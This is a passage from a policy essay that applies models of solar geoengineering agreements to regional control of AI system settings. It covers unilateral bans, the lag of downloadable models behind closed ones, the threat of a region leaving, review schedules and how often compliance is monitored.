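Theory had predicted 67 per cent, since opposing efforts would cancel out and waste money. The pairs wasted less this way than the researchers had expected. Most of the damage came from swings in the level, which was exactly 6 in only 4.4 per cent of rounds, zero or below in about 23 per cent, and 15 or above in about 16 per cent. The researchers think many pairs held back to avoid an escalation, which made it hard for the others to guess what they would do.

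The swings shrank with experience but never disappeared, and they were much smaller when only two pairs played. The experiment had only six groups of six in each version, and real governments can talk to one another, which would probably help. Still, the result is a reason not to judge an agreement by its average. If two governments alternately ban and release an AI system, the average level of access could be reasonable even though the level on any given day suits nobody.

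### Who can change an AI system alone

A leading AI system has no single thermostat, but several parties can change what people get from it without anyone else's consent.

The company has the most precise control, because it can move a setting in either direction for all its users at once, but it controls only its own products.

An AI developer's home government can override an agreement between regions. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered a halt to all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's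 Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the ban to cybersecurity concerns. According to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), the Commerce Department lifted the ban on June 30 after a review. Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day.

One government thus made two models unavailable worldwide for nearly three weeks. This is free driving towards the strict end of the scale, which cannot happen in a geoengineering model where countries can only add cooling. The order was also blunt, since it determined who could use the models, not how they should answer. Customers could turn to other systems in the meantime. Horton and colleagues describe a similar case in aircraft makers, which depend so heavily on their home governments that they would be unlikely to build a geoengineering fleet against those governments'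 wishes.

A rival developer can offer a capable system with fewer limits than Anthropic's. This just gives people another choice for tone or family advice, but it can undo the agreement on dangerous research, because someone who wants help with a virus needs only one system that will give it. A common minimum standard therefore has to cover every developer whose models are good enough to be dangerous, and probably their home governments as well.

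Anyone with suitable computers can train a downloadable model to drop its limits, and the developer can't recall the copies. The best downloadable models are some months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) puts the lag in cybersecurity at about half a year.

A limit on the leading closed models may keep a new ability from determined users for only a few months. That time is valuable if defenders use it to repair software or prepare treatments. This estimate is rough at best, because the lag between closed and downloadable models could be quite different for biology, and the largest downloadable models still need expensive hardware.

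Defences like these are the closest AI equivalent to climate countermeasures, and they look better. A vaccine or a software repair reduces the harm from region C's system without cancelling most of the benefits, so region C has no reason to respond by making its system even more permissive. Attacking another country's data centres would be much more like the conflict in Heyen and colleagues' model.

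### When leaving protects a region

A region that runs its own copy of a downloadable model is protected from some decisions made abroad. A foreign company can't change the copy's tone or its views on family life, and a foreign government can't switch it off. A hospital outside the United States that relied on Fable 5 in June would have needed a replacement, but one running its own copy of another model could have carried on. The region gives up a few months of progress and has to do its own training and testing, and the model keeps its developer's values until somebody changes them.

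Leaving doesn't protect a region that wants stricter limits on dangerous research. If A left the shared system and ran its own set at 2, its laboratories would get less help and the risk from other regions' systems would remain. If C left, it would get the full benefit of a permissive system while A and B bore much of the risk, so only C can credibly threaten to leave over this setting.

The strength of the threat depends on how much worse C's own system would be. If using an older model cost C a loss of *k* per head, C would stay as long as

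(9 − x)² ≤ k, or x ≥ 9 − √k

C accepts the population-weighted mean of 4.45 if *k* is at least 20.7. It requires a setting of at least 5 if *k* is 16, and at least 7 if *k* is 4. As downloadable models catch up, *k* falls, and the others may have to accept a more permissive setting to keep C in the agreement. A would rather accept a setting of 7 than let C leave, because A's loss is 25 at that setting and 49 if C's own system exposes everyone to the risk of a 9. Payments, or supervised access for C's laboratories, might keep C in at a lower setting.

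Whether a region can leave without causing harm depends on what it changes. An agreement could let regions leave freely over tone, language and family advice, but still hold them to the shared minimum rules on dangerous research after they leave. This would be hard to enforce, but it would restrict regions less than forbidding them to have their own systems.

### Keeping the agreement up to date

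An agreement that suits everyone today can fail as their interests change. Rickels and colleagues use the term "swing" countries for those near the best temperature, which can switch sides within a decade. They consider these countries the most influential in deciding how much cooling to do.

Under the median rule, the shared setting follows region B's ideal. If B's ideal rises from 5 to 6, so does the setting, but if A's rises from 2 to 3, the setting stays at 5. Researchers with a limited budget should therefore survey B most often, and the others often enough to notice if one of them has moved past B.

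The agreement needs fixed review dates, because a region that likes the current setting will otherwise keep putting off the discussion. A review about every six months seems reasonable, because by then downloadable models may have caught up with the leading companies' current models, and many people could use them to get around a limit that only those companies apply.

Some events should reopen the choice earlier, such as a serious incident, a downloadable model that passes an agreed test of dangerous ability, or a new developer that refuses to take part. The regions should write these triggers down in advance with measurable thresholds, or they will argue about whether an event counts. A trigger should start a review without fixing the new value in advance, because an automatic change would make the agreement a bet on whether the event happens.

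Lehmann (2023), in *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements*, shows why monitoring matters. Two countries can keep an agreement or break it, and once either breaks it they fight forever. Let *Lc* be a country's loss in each period under the agreement, *Ld* its loss in a period when it cheats, and *Ln* its loss in each period of fighting. It keeps the agreement if

δ ≥ (Lc − Ld) / (Ln − Ld)

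where δ is how much it values the next period compared with the present one. In Lehmann's example one country wants 2 units of cooling and the other 1 unit of warming. For the first country the three losses come to 2.83, 1.71 and 7.33, so δ needs to be only 0.2. The other country's losses are different but give the same figure.

That assumes everyone notices cheating at once. Lehmann warns that the incentives change radically if they don't, but his model leaves this out. If we extend it so that cheating goes unnoticed for *n* periods, the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 0.2. Then δ must be at least 0.67 with a delay of four periods, and at least 0.85 with a delay of ten. An impatient government might therefore keep an agreement if others check it every week, but break it if they check only once a year.

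A company can change a system prompt within hours, so monitors would need to test AI systems continually. They could send the same kinds of request to every regional version and every important downloadable model, keeping the exact wording secret so nobody can train a model to pass the tests. They would also need to know which version a user gets.

The agreement should also limit sudden changes. Rickels and colleagues point out that reaching even the efficient level of cooling at once would have drawbacks, and that a gradual approach would probably be better. Gradual steps also reduce swings like those in the laboratory. If six governments each see that a level is 2 units too low and add 2, they overshoot by 10, whereas adding a third of a unit each would bring them to the target.

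For dangerous research, the limit on raising the setting should be tighter than the limit on lowering it, because nobody can take back help that a system has already given. The regions might allow a rise of at most half a point at each review but permit an immediate cut in an emergency. Any such cut should expire after a few weeks unless the regions renew it. Otherwise a region that wanted a lower setting all along could declare an emergency and never end it. Hospitals and other essential users should keep supervised access during the cut.
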